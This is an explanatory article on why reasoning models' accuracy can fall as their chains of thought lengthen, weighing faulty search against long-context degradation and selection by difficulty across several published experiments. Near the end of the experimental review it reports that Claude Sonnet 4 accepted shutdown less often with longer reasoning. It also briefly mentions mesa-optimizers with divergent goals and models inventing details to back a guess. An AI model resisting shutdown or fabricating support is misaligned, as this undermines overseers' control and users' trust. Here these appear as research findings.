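# Long-Context Degradation as a Confound When Longer Reasoning Lowers Accuracy

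## Search or context length: two explanations for accuracy that falls as reasoning grows

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out a long passage of working, called the reasoning trace or chain of thought, before it gives its answer. Longer traces usually help such models solve more problems in mathematics, programming and logic, but there are exceptions. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of these models, describes accuracy that rises with the length of the trace, peaks and then declines. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) presents tasks built so that several models do worse the longer they reason. Reasoning-length inverse scaling is this fall in accuracy on the same task as the number of tokens in the trace rises.

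A drop in accuracy as reasoning grows is consistent with two explanations. The more obvious one is that the extra reasoning went wrong, with the model second-guessing a correct answer or pursuing something irrelevant. The other is that the trace makes the context longer, and language models tend to use the same information less well when more text surrounds it.

### How a reasoning trace lengthens the context

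Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The context is everything a model can attend to when it produces the next token, including the instructions, the question, any documents, and whatever the model has written so far. Context length is the number of tokens in the context, and the context window is the maximum length a model accepts. *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (Al-Negheimish, Ilieva and Kim, 2026) tested eight reasoning models with windows of between 256,000 and a million tokens. A reasoning trace of 16,000 tokens fits easily in any of these windows, so errors at that length are not caused by exceeding the window.

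Attention is the operation by which a model draws on its context. For the token it is working on, the model computes a query vector $q$; every token $i$ in the context has a key vector $k_i$ and a value vector $v_i$. The weight on token $i$ is

$$w_i = \frac{\exp(q \cdot k_i/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_j \exp(q \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}$$

where $d$ is the number of dimensions of a key, and the output is the sum of the values under these weights. The weights add up to one, so tokens compete for them. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that one token holds the fact the model needs, and that its exponentiated score is 1,000 times that of any other. Among 2,000 other tokens it takes a third of the weight; among 16,000 it takes about 6%. Real models run many attention heads in parallel and can learn much sharper scores than this, which makes dilution a candidate mechanism and no more.

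Models store the keys and values of past tokens in a key-value cache to avoid recomputing them. An experimenter can remove part of a reasoning trace by dropping its entries from the cache, but the model computed the entries for later tokens while the deleted part was still in context, so they may retain information from it. Recomputing the cache from the shortened text avoids this problem.

An ordinary language model passes each token once through a fixed number of layers, so it has to write more to compute more before it answers. Reasoning models learn to do this largely through reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers to problems with checkable solutions. Hu and colleagues cite evidence that this training leaves the effective depth of computation per token roughly unchanged, and that the gains therefore come from longer contexts.

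Each reasoning token adds a step of deliberation and also makes the context one token longer, which puts the question one token further back. An experiment that varies only how long a model reasons therefore changes deliberation and context length by the same amount.

### The rival explanations

One explanation is that accuracy falls because the search process goes wrong. Search is the deliberation in the reasoning trace, where the model proposes solutions and checks, revises or abandons them. Hu and colleagues describe it as a loop of generating hypotheses, expanding one of them step by step, and verifying the result, and each part can fail. A model may generate many approaches without following a promising one to its end, write pages on a trivial sum, or fail to notice that it already has the right answer and continue until it loses it. Gema and colleagues interpret much of their evidence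 this way, as models fixating on irrelevant details or drifting from reasonable assumptions to spurious ones.

Accumulated mistakes also belong under this heading. If a solution needs every step to be right, and each step has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, then all the steps are right 82% of the time in a 200-step solution but only 67% of the time in a 400-step one. Accuracy falls because there are more steps that could go wrong, even though the model is as reliable at step 400 as at step one.

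The competing explanation is long-context degradation, in which a model uses the same information less well because more tokens are in the context or stand between the information and its use. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, placed the evidence for a problem at the start of a prompt and the question at the end, with filler between them. Accuracy fell even when the filler was blank space. It also fell when they masked the filler so that the model could attend only to the evidence and the question, which left the distance between the two as the only difference from the short prompt. If that result is right, dilution of attention cannot be the whole mechanism. The long prompts required no more deliberation than the short ones, so a harmful search is a poor explanation of the loss.

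Du and colleagues conjecture that the same weakness might explain why long chains of thought sometimes lower accuracy. However, they tested older models, including Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o, and filler in a prompt differs from a trace the model wrote itself. *Attention-Aligned Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2025) applies the idea directly to traces. Its method steers attention to counter drift over many steps, and accuracy under that method held up well as chains grew longer. The two explanations are easy to confuse. For example, Gema and colleagues report that models had trouble keeping their focus on long deductive puzzles, which fits a bad search and a long context equally well.

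Length may also do no harm at all. Longer reasoning can be less accurate because hard questions and confused attempts produce both length and errors, an effect called selection by difficulty. *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (Zhou, Rong and Lin, 2026) gives a toy example. Four chains of thought are running, and three of them hold a correct answer, so accuracy is 75%. Two of the correct chains then finish. Only one of the two still running is correct, so accuracy among unfinished chains has dropped to 50%, although no answer has changed.

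They turn the toy case into an identity. Let $A(T)$ be 1 if the answer forced from a chain at $T$ tokens is correct and 0 if it is not, let $\tau$ be the length at which the chain ends, and let $M(T)$ be the average of $A(T)$ over chains still running at $T$. Then for a larger budget $T'$,

$$M(T')-M(T)=\mathbb{E}[A(T')-A(T)\mid \tau\ge T']+\big(\mathbb{E}[A(T)\mid \tau\ge T']-\mathbb{E}[A(T)\mid \tau\ge T]\big)$$

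The term before the bracket, the within-chain term, compares the same chains at two budgets. The bracket measures only the change in which chains remain. It accounted for the declines that Zhou and colleagues saw in the models they tested, none larger than about 8 billion parameters. The within-chain term cannot separate search from context length, because it is the joint effect of more deliberation and a longer context. It can be positive even when the longer context lowers accuracy, if search raises accuracy by more.

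Comparing attempts at the same question does not fully remove selection effects. In a case study in *SEER* (2025), a 7-billion-parameter model attempted one programming problem repeatedly. The median length was 9,489 tokens for failed attempts and 8,296 for successful ones. *SEER* interprets this as a sign that overlong reasoning can hurt accuracy. But an attempt that went wrong early would also run long, and it would have failed at any length.

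Search and context can also both contribute, when the harm comes from what the context contains. An error made during the search stays in the trace and can affect every later token. If earlier errors make new ones more likely, a tendency known as self-conditioning, then errors from the search lead to more errors through the context. *Through the Valley* (2025) hypothesizes more loosely that, in small models trained on long chains of thought, mistakes accumulate in longer outputs and lower accuracy.

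Content can affect accuracy independently of length. Zhou and colleagues inserted a short remark at 90 points where a 1.5-billion-parameter model had a correct answer. The remark announced an error and supplied a false correction. When the model was forced to answer immediately afterwards, it was right only 32% of the time, even though the remark added almost nothing to the context length. When it could continue reasoning, it ended with the right answer in 94% of cases, about as often as without the remark.

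### What each explanation predicts

An experimenter can separate the two explanations by intervening on the reasoning trace. The experimenter can assign the reasoning length at random, for instance by forced continuation, which replaces the token that would end the model's thinking with a word such as "Wait". Padding adds tokens that contribute nothing to the solution, so it lengthens only the context. Truncation cuts a trace at a chosen point and requires the model to answer from what remains. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) truncates one trace at successive points and compares the full trace with the shortest prefix that reaches the highest accuracy. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) similarly tracks correctness across prefixes. Summarization replaces earlier reasoning with a short text so that the model can continue in a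 small context. An experimenter can also delete errors from the trace, ideally replacing them with neutral text to keep the length constant.

The table sets out the predictions of each explanation in its pure form.

| Explanation | Length assigned at random | Short trace padded | Long trace truncated | Long deliberation with summaries | Errors deleted, length kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The search process does harm | Accuracy falls | No loss | Earlier answers beat the final one | Loss remains | Past damage goes; later steps fail as often as before |
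| Long-context degradation does harm | Accuracy falls | Full loss | Earlier answers beat the final one | Loss disappears | No recovery |
| Selection by difficulty | No fall | No loss | Earlier answers are no better than the final one | No change on a given question | No recovery on hard questions |
| Errors in the context do harm (mixed case) | Accuracy falls where traces contain errors | No loss from neutral filler | Answers from before the errors beat the final one | Loss disappears if the summary omits the errors, remains if it repeats them | Recovery |

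Truncating a reasoning trace removes both deliberation and context. If an early answer is more accurate than the final one, that counts against pure selection, but it doesn't show whether search or context length caused the decline.

Reasoning length is also hard to assign at random. An experimenter can randomize the requested length but can't fully control how much the model writes. Gema and colleagues found only a modest positive correlation between the reasoning budget they asked for and the number of tokens the models wrote. Forced continuation gets closer to a set length, but the "Wait" it inserts hints that something may be wrong. A model that then abandons a correct answer may be responding to that hint rather than to the extra length.

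### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose a model answers 80% of questions correctly after 2,000 reasoning tokens and 65% after 16,000, and that the experimenter assigned the lengths at random. These figures are hypothetical, but *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) reports a similar drop under forced continuation, from 87.3% accuracy at an average of 1,100 tokens to 70.3% at 15,980.

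$A(s, c)$ is the accuracy, in per cent, after $s$ thousand tokens of deliberation in a context of $c$ thousand tokens, ignoring the length of the question. The experiment measured $A(2,2)=80$ and $A(16,16)=65$. Two more conditions would complete the two-by-two design. Padding the short trace to 16,000 tokens would give $A(2,16)$, and letting the model deliberate for 16,000 tokens while summaries keep its context near 2,000 would give $A(16,2)$.

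| Condition (all figures invented) | If only context length matters | If only search matters | A split result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 tokens of deliberation, short context | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 2,000 tokens of deliberation, padded to 16,000 | 65% | 80% | 75% |
| 16,000 tokens of deliberation, short context | 80% | 65% | 70% |
| 16,000 tokens of deliberation, long context | 65% | 65% | 65% |

In the split result, padding alone lowers accuracy by 5 points and deliberation alone lowers it by 10. These add up to the original 15-point loss, which suggests, but does not prove, that a third of the loss comes from context length and the rest from search.

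Without random assignment, differences in question difficulty could look like harm from search. Suppose 80% and 65% were the accuracies of traces that happened to come out short and long, and the long traces were less accurate only because their questions were harder. Padding the short traces would leave them at 80%, because their questions would still be easy, and summarizing along the way would leave the long ones at 65%. These results would match the "only search matters" column even though search did no harm.

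Even with random assignment the division into 5 and 10 holds only if the effects add. In general the loss has a further part:

$$A(2,2)-A(16,16)=[A(2,2)-A(2,16)]+[A(2,2)-A(16,2)]+I$$

where the interaction is $I=A(2,16)+A(16,2)-A(2,2)-A(16,16)$. With 75 and 70 it is zero. Had both conditions come out at 79%, each effect alone would cost 1 point and the interaction 13, which would mean that long deliberation is harmless in a short context, and a long context harmless to a short deliberation, and that the trouble starts when a model has to deliberate across a long context. Had both come out at 68%, the separate losses would be 12 points each, 24 in all against an actual loss of 15, as would happen if both effects spoiled many of the same questions.

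The effects of search and context length probably interact. Checking an earlier step means finding it again, so a weakness in using distant text should hurt a model that checks its work more than one that does not. Padding may also change the deliberation itself. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) reports that a long input shortens reasoning traces and suppresses self-checking. In one experiment, the researchers took traces that models had written under a long input to Olympiad-level mathematics problems, appended an instruction to check everything again, and let the models continue with or without the long input. The extra reasoning helped in both conditions, but it helped more without the long input, where the models reviewed their work for longer and ended with better answers, although the trace up to that point was the same. A padded condition may therefore measure the accuracy lost to a longer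 context plus the accuracy lost to a less thorough search.

The choice of scale also matters, because statistical models of accuracy usually use log-odds, the logarithm of $p/(1-p)$, and effects that add on that scale do not add in percentage points. In the split result, padding lowers accuracy from 80% to 75%, which cuts the odds of a correct answer from 4 to 3. The same proportional cut would lower a model's accuracy from 98% only to 97.4%. A real context effect can therefore look negligible on a task where the model is nearly perfect.

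Al-Negheimish and colleagues encountered this confound with long prompts rather than long reasoning traces. They gave models small logic programs in Prolog and asked whether a statement followed from them. Deeper proofs needed more rules, so proof depth and context length had a correlation of 0.97. In a regression on log-odds, context length accounted for nearly all the loss (a coefficient of −1.48, against −0.15 for depth), but they point out that with such a high correlation, the split depends mostly on noise. When they held the context fixed by asking questions of different depths about the same program, both factors lowered accuracy by comparable amounts (−0.54 for context length and −0.36 for depth).

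The accuracies behind those coefficients, averaged over four open-weight models, show that whether length hurts shallow or deep questions more depends on the units. On questions that needed no rule, accuracy fell from 99.1% in programs with a median of 133 tokens to 85.5% in programs of about 2,600 tokens. On questions four steps deep, it fell from 97.8% at about 350 tokens to 77.3% at 2,600. The drop in percentage points was larger for the deeper questions (roughly 20 against 14), but the drop in odds was larger for the shallow ones (19-fold against 13-fold). The design also has no deep proofs in very short programs, because a program must contain the rules its proof uses, and no reanalysis can fill that gap. The longer programs also differ from the short ones in more than length, because the rules that a shallow question leaves unused are plausible distractors.

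### Compute gains as evidence of learned search

Researchers use gains from extra computation as a sign that a network has learned to search or plan, so which explanation is right matters for more than getting the best accuracy out of a model.

The inference comes from *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* by Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019). They trained a recurrent network, one that updates an internal state step by step, to play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. The network had no built-in planning procedure, so they judged whether it planned by its behaviour. One criterion was that "the more the algorithm thinks, the better its performance should be". They made the trained network stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level, which gave it more computation on the same input. Its success rate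 on levels of medium difficulty rose by about 5%, while a simpler recurrent network showed no such gain. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) confirms the effect and explains that an agent able to plan could use the extra steps to refine its plan.

A gain in accuracy from extra thinking time is evidence of something weaker than search in the strict sense. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, define a plan as a sequence of future actions and search as generating several plans, evaluating their outcomes and selecting the best. In a network of the same design, they found that six thinking steps raised the success rate by 4.7%, with a slight drop beyond sixteen. During those six steps, the plan they could read from the network's internal state grew longer and more accurate. But they found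 no representation of competing plans with values attached, and the benefit of thinking time did not track the amount of work a standard search algorithm would need on the same level. They conclude, with low confidence, that the network improves one plan without searching among several. They connect the question to safety through mesa-optimizers, AI systems that have learned to pursue goals through internal reasoning and whose goals may differ from the training objective. Determining whether a network is a mesa-optimizer involves finding out whether it searches, and for what.

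Context length mainly undermines the reverse inference, from no gain to no search. The Sokoban network has an internal state of fixed size, so a thinking step adds only computation. A language model has no such clean test, because its thinking steps are tokens, which also lengthen the context. In another version of the invented example, 16,000 tokens of deliberation would raise accuracy from 80% to 90% in a short context, but a 16,000-token context lowers it by 25 points. If the effects add, the model scores 65% after long reasoning. The ordinary curve falls from 80% to 65%, as before, and an observer would conclude that the model's search is harmful or negligible, even though it adds ten points. That gain would be visible only in the short-context condition, where accuracy is 90%.

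Something similar has happened with recurrent networks. *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks* (Bansal, Emam et al., 2022) studied networks that apply the same block of layers repeatedly. Some solved problems larger than any in their training, but their accuracy collapsed with further iterations. Tests run only at high iteration counts would have suggested that these networks had learned no usable procedure. The paper fixed the collapse by feeding the original problem back in at every iteration, which it calls recall. On a task of computing running sums over 512-bit strings, after training on 32-bit strings, networks of the older design scored 0%, while networks with recall and a modified training objective scored 97%. Recall was the decisive change, since networks trained with the modified objective but without recall solved at most a handful of the long strings, whereas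 those with recall and the old objective reached the same final accuracy in about twice as many iterations.

The parallel with language models is loose. The networks with recall were trained separately from scratch, so their success does not prove that the networks without recall had learned a sound procedure for long strings that forgetting then masked. Also, in the older design, a fixed-size internal state decayed, whereas a reasoning model still has the question word for word in its context, however many tokens it has written.

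## What experiments on reasoning length have found

Researchers vary reasoning length in three ways. They can sample several answers to the same question and compare the short traces with the long ones. They can request a length, by giving a token budget in the prompt or choosing an effort level such as "low" or "high". Or they can use forced continuation, which makes the model continue past the point where it would have stopped. Accuracy can rise with length under one method and fall under another, even for the same model on the same questions. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) notes more generally that results from inference methods are hard to compare if researchers report accuracy without the protocol they used.

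### Observed, requested and forced length

Comparisons of natural samples are observational because the model determines the length of each trace. Whatever made an attempt long may also have made it wrong. Experimenters can assign a requested budget, since every question can be run at every budget, but the model may not use the length requested. Comparing budgets therefore measures the effect of the request rather than the effect of the length itself. Forced continuation assigns extra reasoning more directly, although the model still determines how much it writes after each insertion.

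In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) tried all three on one model. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model, on 1,000 questions with reasoning traces from a Google model, and tested it on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for high-school students. When they forced the model to continue by inserting "Wait", accuracy rose from 50% to 57% (two more problems), at an average of 7,320 tokens. The gain had flattened out by the sixth insertion, and inserting "Wait" too often could send the model into repetitive loops.

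Selecting natural samples by length gave the opposite trend. Muennighoff and colleagues resampled answers until every reasoning trace was shorter than a limit, which they varied from 3,500 to 16,000 tokens. Accuracy tended to fall as they raised the limit, although the strictest limit took an average of 655 attempts per sample. They suspect that the model was on the right track from the start in the short traces and was trying to correct earlier mistakes in the long ones.

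When the prompt named a maximum number of tokens, the model stayed within the intended range in only two of five runs, and the average slope of accuracy against length was negative. When the prompt asked for short or long thinking without naming a number, length and accuracy were both higher with the long request, though that comparison used only two runs.

*It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025) attributes most or all of the scaling in *s1* to the lower end of the curve, where the experimenters cut traces short, rather than to forced continuation. At the upper end, accuracy rose with the fourth "Wait" and fell with the fifth.

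Forcing a model to keep reasoning also changes more than length. Muennighoff and colleagues twice prevented a model from ending its reasoning and compared the effects of inserting different words, or none, at those points. With no inserted word, the model scored 90.2% on a set of 500 mathematics problems and 55.1% on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 PhD-level science questions. With "Wait" it scored 93.0% and 59.6%. These gaps amount to 14 problems and 9 questions, so some of the difference may be noise. But the model did slightly worse with no inserted word than when it was allowed to stop, and as well or better with "Wait", so the effect of forcing more reasoning depends partly on how the experimenter prompts it.

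### Tasks on which longer reasoning lowers accuracy

Gema and colleagues tested nine models: Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7, Sonnet 4 and Opus 4; OpenAI's o3-mini, o4-mini and o3; and the open-weight Qwen3-32B, QwQ-32B and a compressed 4-bit version of DeepSeek R1.

Gema and colleagues used two main set-ups. In "controlled overthinking", the system prompt included a token budget, a phrase such as "think harder", and an instruction in capitals to use all of the thinking tokens. Budgets ranged from zero to 16,384 tokens, except for OpenAI's models, which used their built-in low, medium and high settings. In "natural overthinking", the prompt mentioned no budget. They sampled five responses per question, ranked them from shortest to longest, and compared accuracy at each rank across all questions. Every question contributes to every rank, so differences in difficulty between questions cannot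 produce a trend. Confused attempts could still produce one if they tend to be both longer and less accurate.

They called a trend inverse if accuracy fell by more than 2% and the 95% confidence intervals did not overlap. Changes of more than 2% with overlapping intervals counted as noisy, and smaller changes counted as flat. The decline needed to count as inverse depends on the number of questions in the task. With 200 questions and accuracy near 50%, each interval extends about 7 points either way, so accuracy has to fall by roughly 14 points before the intervals separate. With 2,500 questions, a fall of 4 points is enough.

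In the simplest tasks, the model has to count two objects. In an example from Gema and colleagues, the model reads about an apple and an orange, then a friend's riddle about a 61% probability that they are a Red Delicious and a Navel, and has to say how many fruits there are. The answer is always 2. There are 2,500 questions with mathematical distractors (Misleading Math) and 2,500 with snippets of Python code (Misleading Python). Each question has one to five distractors.

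Claude Opus 4 answered nearly all the Misleading Math questions correctly with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy dropped to between 85% and 90% as its reasoning traces grew. On Misleading Python, its accuracy fell from near-perfect to about 80% under requested budgets. DeepSeek R1 had the largest drop. In natural samples with five mathematical distractors, its accuracy was 70% for the shortest responses and 30% for the longest. R1 had no comparable drop when the budget was requested.

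In another task, the model predicts a student's grade, on a scale from 0 to 10, from data on study hours, sleep, stress and other habits. Study hours are the best predictor, and their correlation with the real grades is 0.73. As Opus 4 reasoned for longer, its predictions depended less on study hours and more on sleep and stress, and its error grew. The last accuracy task consists of 200 Zebra Puzzles, logic puzzles in which the solver fills a grid by combining clues.

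The results differ by family and by set-up.

| Task | Length requested | Length observed in natural samples |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading Math | Claude models fall; OpenAI models stay near-perfect; Qwen3 and QwQ rise; R1 is noisy | Claude and open-weight models fall, R1 most; o4-mini falls slightly with several distractors; o3-mini and o3 stay near-perfect |
| Misleading Python | Claude models fall; OpenAI models rise, from lower accuracy; QwQ and R1 are stable | Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 fall; little clear trend elsewhere |
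| Grades, no examples in the prompt | Sonnet 3.7, Opus 4, o3-mini and R1 get worse; Qwen3 improves; the rest are noisy | Sonnet 3.7 and o3-mini get worse; the rest are flat or noisy |
| Zebra Puzzles | Claude models and o3-mini mostly rise, Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 with a dip on the way; the rest are mostly noisy | All nine models fall |

On the Zebra Puzzles, four models tended to do better when Gema and colleagues requested longer reasoning, yet in natural samples every model's longer traces were less accurate. Gema and colleagues suggest that an explicit budget discourages aimless exploration, because in the longest natural traces the models often tried every configuration and second-guessed sound deductions. The same reversal would appear if extra reasoning did no harm and the attempts that went wrong simply ran longer, so the natural samples for this task are weak evidence that length lowers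 accuracy.

The Claude results on the counting tasks are stronger, because accuracy fell with longer reasoning both when Gema and colleagues requested the length and when they only observed it. The forceful instruction to use every token isn't the whole cause. When they told the models that they did not need to use the full budget, the accuracy of Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 still declined on both counting tasks.

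Different model families failed in different ways. Claude models became absorbed in the distractors, and often considered the simple answer partway through their reasoning before returning to the irrelevant numbers. Abandoning a correct answer looks like a failure of search, though difficulty using a question far back in the context could also contribute.

OpenAI's models mostly ignored the distractors, but familiar framings misled them. Gema and colleagues wrote trivial counting questions in the style of famous paradoxes, such as a birthday puzzle that ends by asking how many rooms there are. Models recognized the paradox and applied its elaborate solution. Adding distractors made these prompts longer but tended to raise accuracy, most clearly for o3, apparently because the paradox became harder to recognize.

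"Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute" also tested models on 15 sets of questions about behaviour relevant to AI safety. Most trends were flat or noisy. The clearest exception was a test of attitudes to being shut down. As reasoning grew longer, the share of responses accepting shutdown fell from 60% to 47% for Claude Sonnet 4 and rose from 72% to 76% for o3. These figures measure stated preferences rather than accuracy, so it is unclear whether poor use of long context would raise or lower them.

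### Where the decline did not appear

Gema and colleagues found that longer reasoning barely changed the accuracy of Claude Sonnet 4, o4-mini and o3 on four standard sets of grade-school arithmetic problems (MultiArith, ASDiv, GSM8K and GSM-IC, which adds irrelevant sentences to the problems). However, the traces stayed under 1,000 tokens, shorter than those for Misleading Math, so these results don't show how long traces would affect accuracy.

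They also tried nine tasks from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest that collected tasks on which larger models do worse than smaller ones. Accuracy mostly stayed flat or rose as reasoning got longer. On one task, which tests whether a model can avoid completing a well-known phrase from memory, Sonnet 4 was less accurate with reasoning than without it, but longer reasoning did not lower its accuracy further.

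The paper has no control for context length, such as padding short traces or letting a model deliberate for a long time in a short context. Gema and colleagues did check that the puzzles fit within their token limits. At about 100 tokens per deduction, an 8-by-8 grid needs some 6,400 tokens if the solver never backtracks, well below their cap of 16,000 reasoning tokens. This rules out a lack of room for the solution, but a model could still use its context less well as the trace grows.

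Some of their results bear indirectly on context length. When they replaced the mathematical and Python distractors with remarks about AI alignment, cognitive biases or philosophy, accuracy stayed near-perfect at every reasoning length, falling by at most about 2 points. The question was the same and the traces still varied in length, so length alone did little harm there. But the question is so easy that a real effect might barely show in percentage points.

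In the grade-prediction task, putting 8 or 16 worked examples in the prompt lengthened the context but removed the decline in accuracy for every model except o3-mini. If a longer context were the main cause of the decline, the examples should have made accuracy worse, but they also gave the models real grades to compare against, and that help could easily outweigh a modest harm from the extra tokens.

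### Forced continuation and self-revision

In *Revisiting the Test-Time Scaling of o1-like Models*, Zeng, Cheng and colleagues (2025) examined what the additional tokens consist of. They tested DeepSeek R1, three smaller models trained on its outputs, LIMO, and an early version of QwQ, sampling five solutions per question on three mathematics benchmarks and GPQA Diamond. The longest solutions were about twice as long as the shortest, but accuracy differed much less, and in some cases it fell with length, mainly on the harder mathematics. Among questions that a model answered correctly on only some attempts, the correct solutions were shorter on average for every model and dataset.

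The experiments ruled out the maximum length as the reason long solutions failed. On AIME problems, a limit below 16,000 tokens reduced accuracy considerably, but raising the limit beyond that helped little. The other experiments allowed 32,000 tokens.

The extra length came mainly from self-revision, passages in which the model revises its earlier work after a word such as "Wait" or "Alternatively". The number of "wait"s rose almost linearly with solution length. To test revision directly, Zeng and colleagues removed the final answer from finished solutions, inserted whichever of the two words the model assigned a higher probability, and repeated this for 40 steps on AIME problems. QwQ and the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, became steadily less accurate. LIMO and the models with 14 and 32 billion parameters improved at first and then fluctuated.

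Revisions turned wrong answers into right ones less than 10% of the time, and for QwQ and the 1.5-billion-parameter model they more often turned right answers into wrong ones. The 14- and 32-billion-parameter models kept their original wrong answer in at least 70% of cases. QwQ kept it in only 32%, so it often replaced one wrong answer with another. The survey by Hu and colleagues cites similar evidence that reflection during reasoning mostly confirms the model's existing answer.

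Zeng and colleagues conclude that longer reasoning fails to help mainly because models are weak at revising. Their data fit that explanation, but each revision also takes place in a longer context than the one before. In the three models that improved, the gains came mainly from revising short solutions, which leave less text to reread. That would favour the long-context explanation, but short solutions may also have come from easier problems or contained errors that were easier to find, and the experiment does not separate these factors from context length.

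Other studies of forced continuation mostly report an early gain that levels off or reverses. *Thinking Long, but Short* (2026) reports that accuracy first rises and then becomes unstable, with repetitive output, and proposes a method for keeping long reasoning stable. The 17-point fall in *Does Thinking More always Help?* is among the larger losses. By contrast, *Budget Internalization* (2026) found a plateau. Inserting "Wait" up to four times, under a limit of 64,000 tokens, added only about 2,600 tokens on average, and accuracy had already levelled off by 16,000 tokens on AIME and GPQA Diamond and by 32,000 on a programming benchmark. Such a small addition is a weak test of whether length does harm.

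### Questions that depend on recall

In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) tested 14 models on three benchmarks of factual questions rather than mathematics problems. The models had to answer from memory, without documents or tools. Depending on what each model supported, the researchers varied reasoning length by changing the effort level, setting a token budget or forcing the model to continue reasoning.

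More reasoning mostly left accuracy flat. For example, o4-mini wrote more than eight times as many tokens at higher effort with almost no change in accuracy. Two Gemini 2.5 models gained over 6% on the SimpleQA benchmark when their reasoning budget rose from 256 to 1,024 tokens, but the smallest budgets had often stopped them before they finished reasoning. Raising the budget from 1,024 to 2,048 tokens brought no further gain on SimpleQA.

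Wrong answers still often became more common. Most models could reply that they didn't know, and longer reasoning made several of them guess more often. On SimpleQA, the share of all questions that GPT-5 mini answered incorrectly rose by over 15 percentage points as its traces grew from about 300 to 3,300 tokens. For gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, 95% of the new errors at higher effort were on questions it had previously declined to answer.

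Zhao and colleagues interpret the traces of gpt-oss-20b as confirmation bias, in which the model proposes a tentative answer and then invents details to support it. They note that the wrong final answer first appeared 46% of the way through a SimpleQA trace at low effort, but only 17% of the way through at high effort. However, the high-effort traces were more than eight times as long on average, so the answer probably appeared after more tokens in them. It also recurred more often after its first appearance than at low effort, which is better evidence for their interpretation.

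They explain the flat accuracy by arguing from information theory that more computation by the same model adds no information about a fact it has not learned and cannot infer from the question. This makes the benchmarks useful for studying the effect of context length, because longer reasoning offers little gain that could hide a general penalty for length. If a few thousand extra tokens had badly impaired the models, accuracy should have dropped. The result is weaker evidence about tasks where the model must find and combine earlier steps, because answering a short factual question requires keeping track of almost nothing in the context.

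### Newer models

No one seems to have published a rerun of the Gema tasks on models released in 2026, so it is unclear whether those failures persist. Broader tests show gains from more effort. *GIM* (2026), a benchmark of tasks that combine several cognitive skills, estimates a separate ability score, in log-odds, for each model at each effort level. From low to high effort, Claude Opus 4.6 gained 0.92, which multiplies the odds of a correct answer on a typical question by about 2.5, and GPT-5.4 gained 0.62. GPT-5.4 Pro gained only 0.012 from high to extra-high effort, well within the margin of error.

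These results are evidence against a general decline in accuracy in current models at the reasoning lengths their effort settings produce. They don't show that the older failures are gone, because Gema and colleagues also found no decline on standard benchmarks, and an average over many tasks can hide a drop on a few.

Distractors still appear to affect how accuracy changes with reasoning length, at least in models from 2025. *Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) added irrelevant or misleading material to 11 datasets and tested seven models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and a later version of DeepSeek R1. With distractors in the prompt, longer traces were less accurate. This extends the pattern well beyond fruit-counting problems, but a distractor that confused a model may also have made its trace longer.

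### Trace lengths beside context windows

Almost all of these declines occurred far below the limits of modern context windows. Among the eight reasoning models that Al-Negheimish and colleagues tested, the smallest window was 256,000 tokens. Gema and colleagues allowed at most 16,000 tokens of reasoning and 10,000 of output, together about a tenth of that window, and Zeng and colleagues set a limit of 32,000 tokens, an eighth of it. Older models had smaller windows. When Muennighoff and colleagues prompted their model to use up to 512 reasoning steps, its response overran the context window on 12 of the 30 AIME problems, and accuracy dropped sharply.

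## Length-matched baselines: harder questions and confused attempts run longer

Accuracy can fall steeply as length increases solely because attempts that run into difficulty are longer, even when all the attempts are at the same question. A model that misreads a problem may keep reasoning because its result looks wrong, so the mistake makes the attempt longer.

To see how large this effect can be, suppose a model gets confused early in 30% of its attempts at a question. Confused attempts are always longer than the others and are correct 30% of the time, while the others are correct 90% of the time. Within each group, length has no effect on accuracy. An experimenter samples five responses, ranks them from shortest to longest and plots accuracy at each rank, as Gema and colleagues did with natural samples. The longest response is confused unless all five attempts avoid confusion, which has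 a probability of $0.7^5$, or about 17%.

| Rank by length (all figures invented) | Share of confused attempts | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.2% | 90% |
| Second | 3% | 88% |
| Third | 16% | 80% |
| Fourth | 47% | 62% |
| Longest | 83% | 40% |

Accuracy falls by 50 points even though length has no effect. DeepSeek R1's accuracy dropped by a similar amount, 40 points, on Misleading Math, but only in natural samples.

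In symbols, let $L$ be the length of a trace and let $z$ record whether the attempt was a confused one. Then

$$P(\text{correct}\mid L)=\sum_z P(\text{correct}\mid z)\,P(z\mid L)$$

Only the last factor, the share of confused attempts at each length, depends on length. An experimenter who could observe $z$ would find no difference in accuracy between long and short attempts with the same $z$.

### Evidence that failing attempts run longer

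This pattern also occurs within single problems in real traces. *Re²* (2026), a paper on training models to re-solve problems, sampled 128 responses per problem and found that longer traces were less accurate, both across the whole dataset and for individual problems of varying difficulty. The researchers also read traces of different lengths for the same problem and attributed the long ones mostly to critical early mistakes, such as a wrong solution path, from which the model was unlikely to recover however much it wrote. Reading cases doesn't show how much of the correlation such mistakes explain, but it suggests that confused attempts like those in the invented example occur in real traces.

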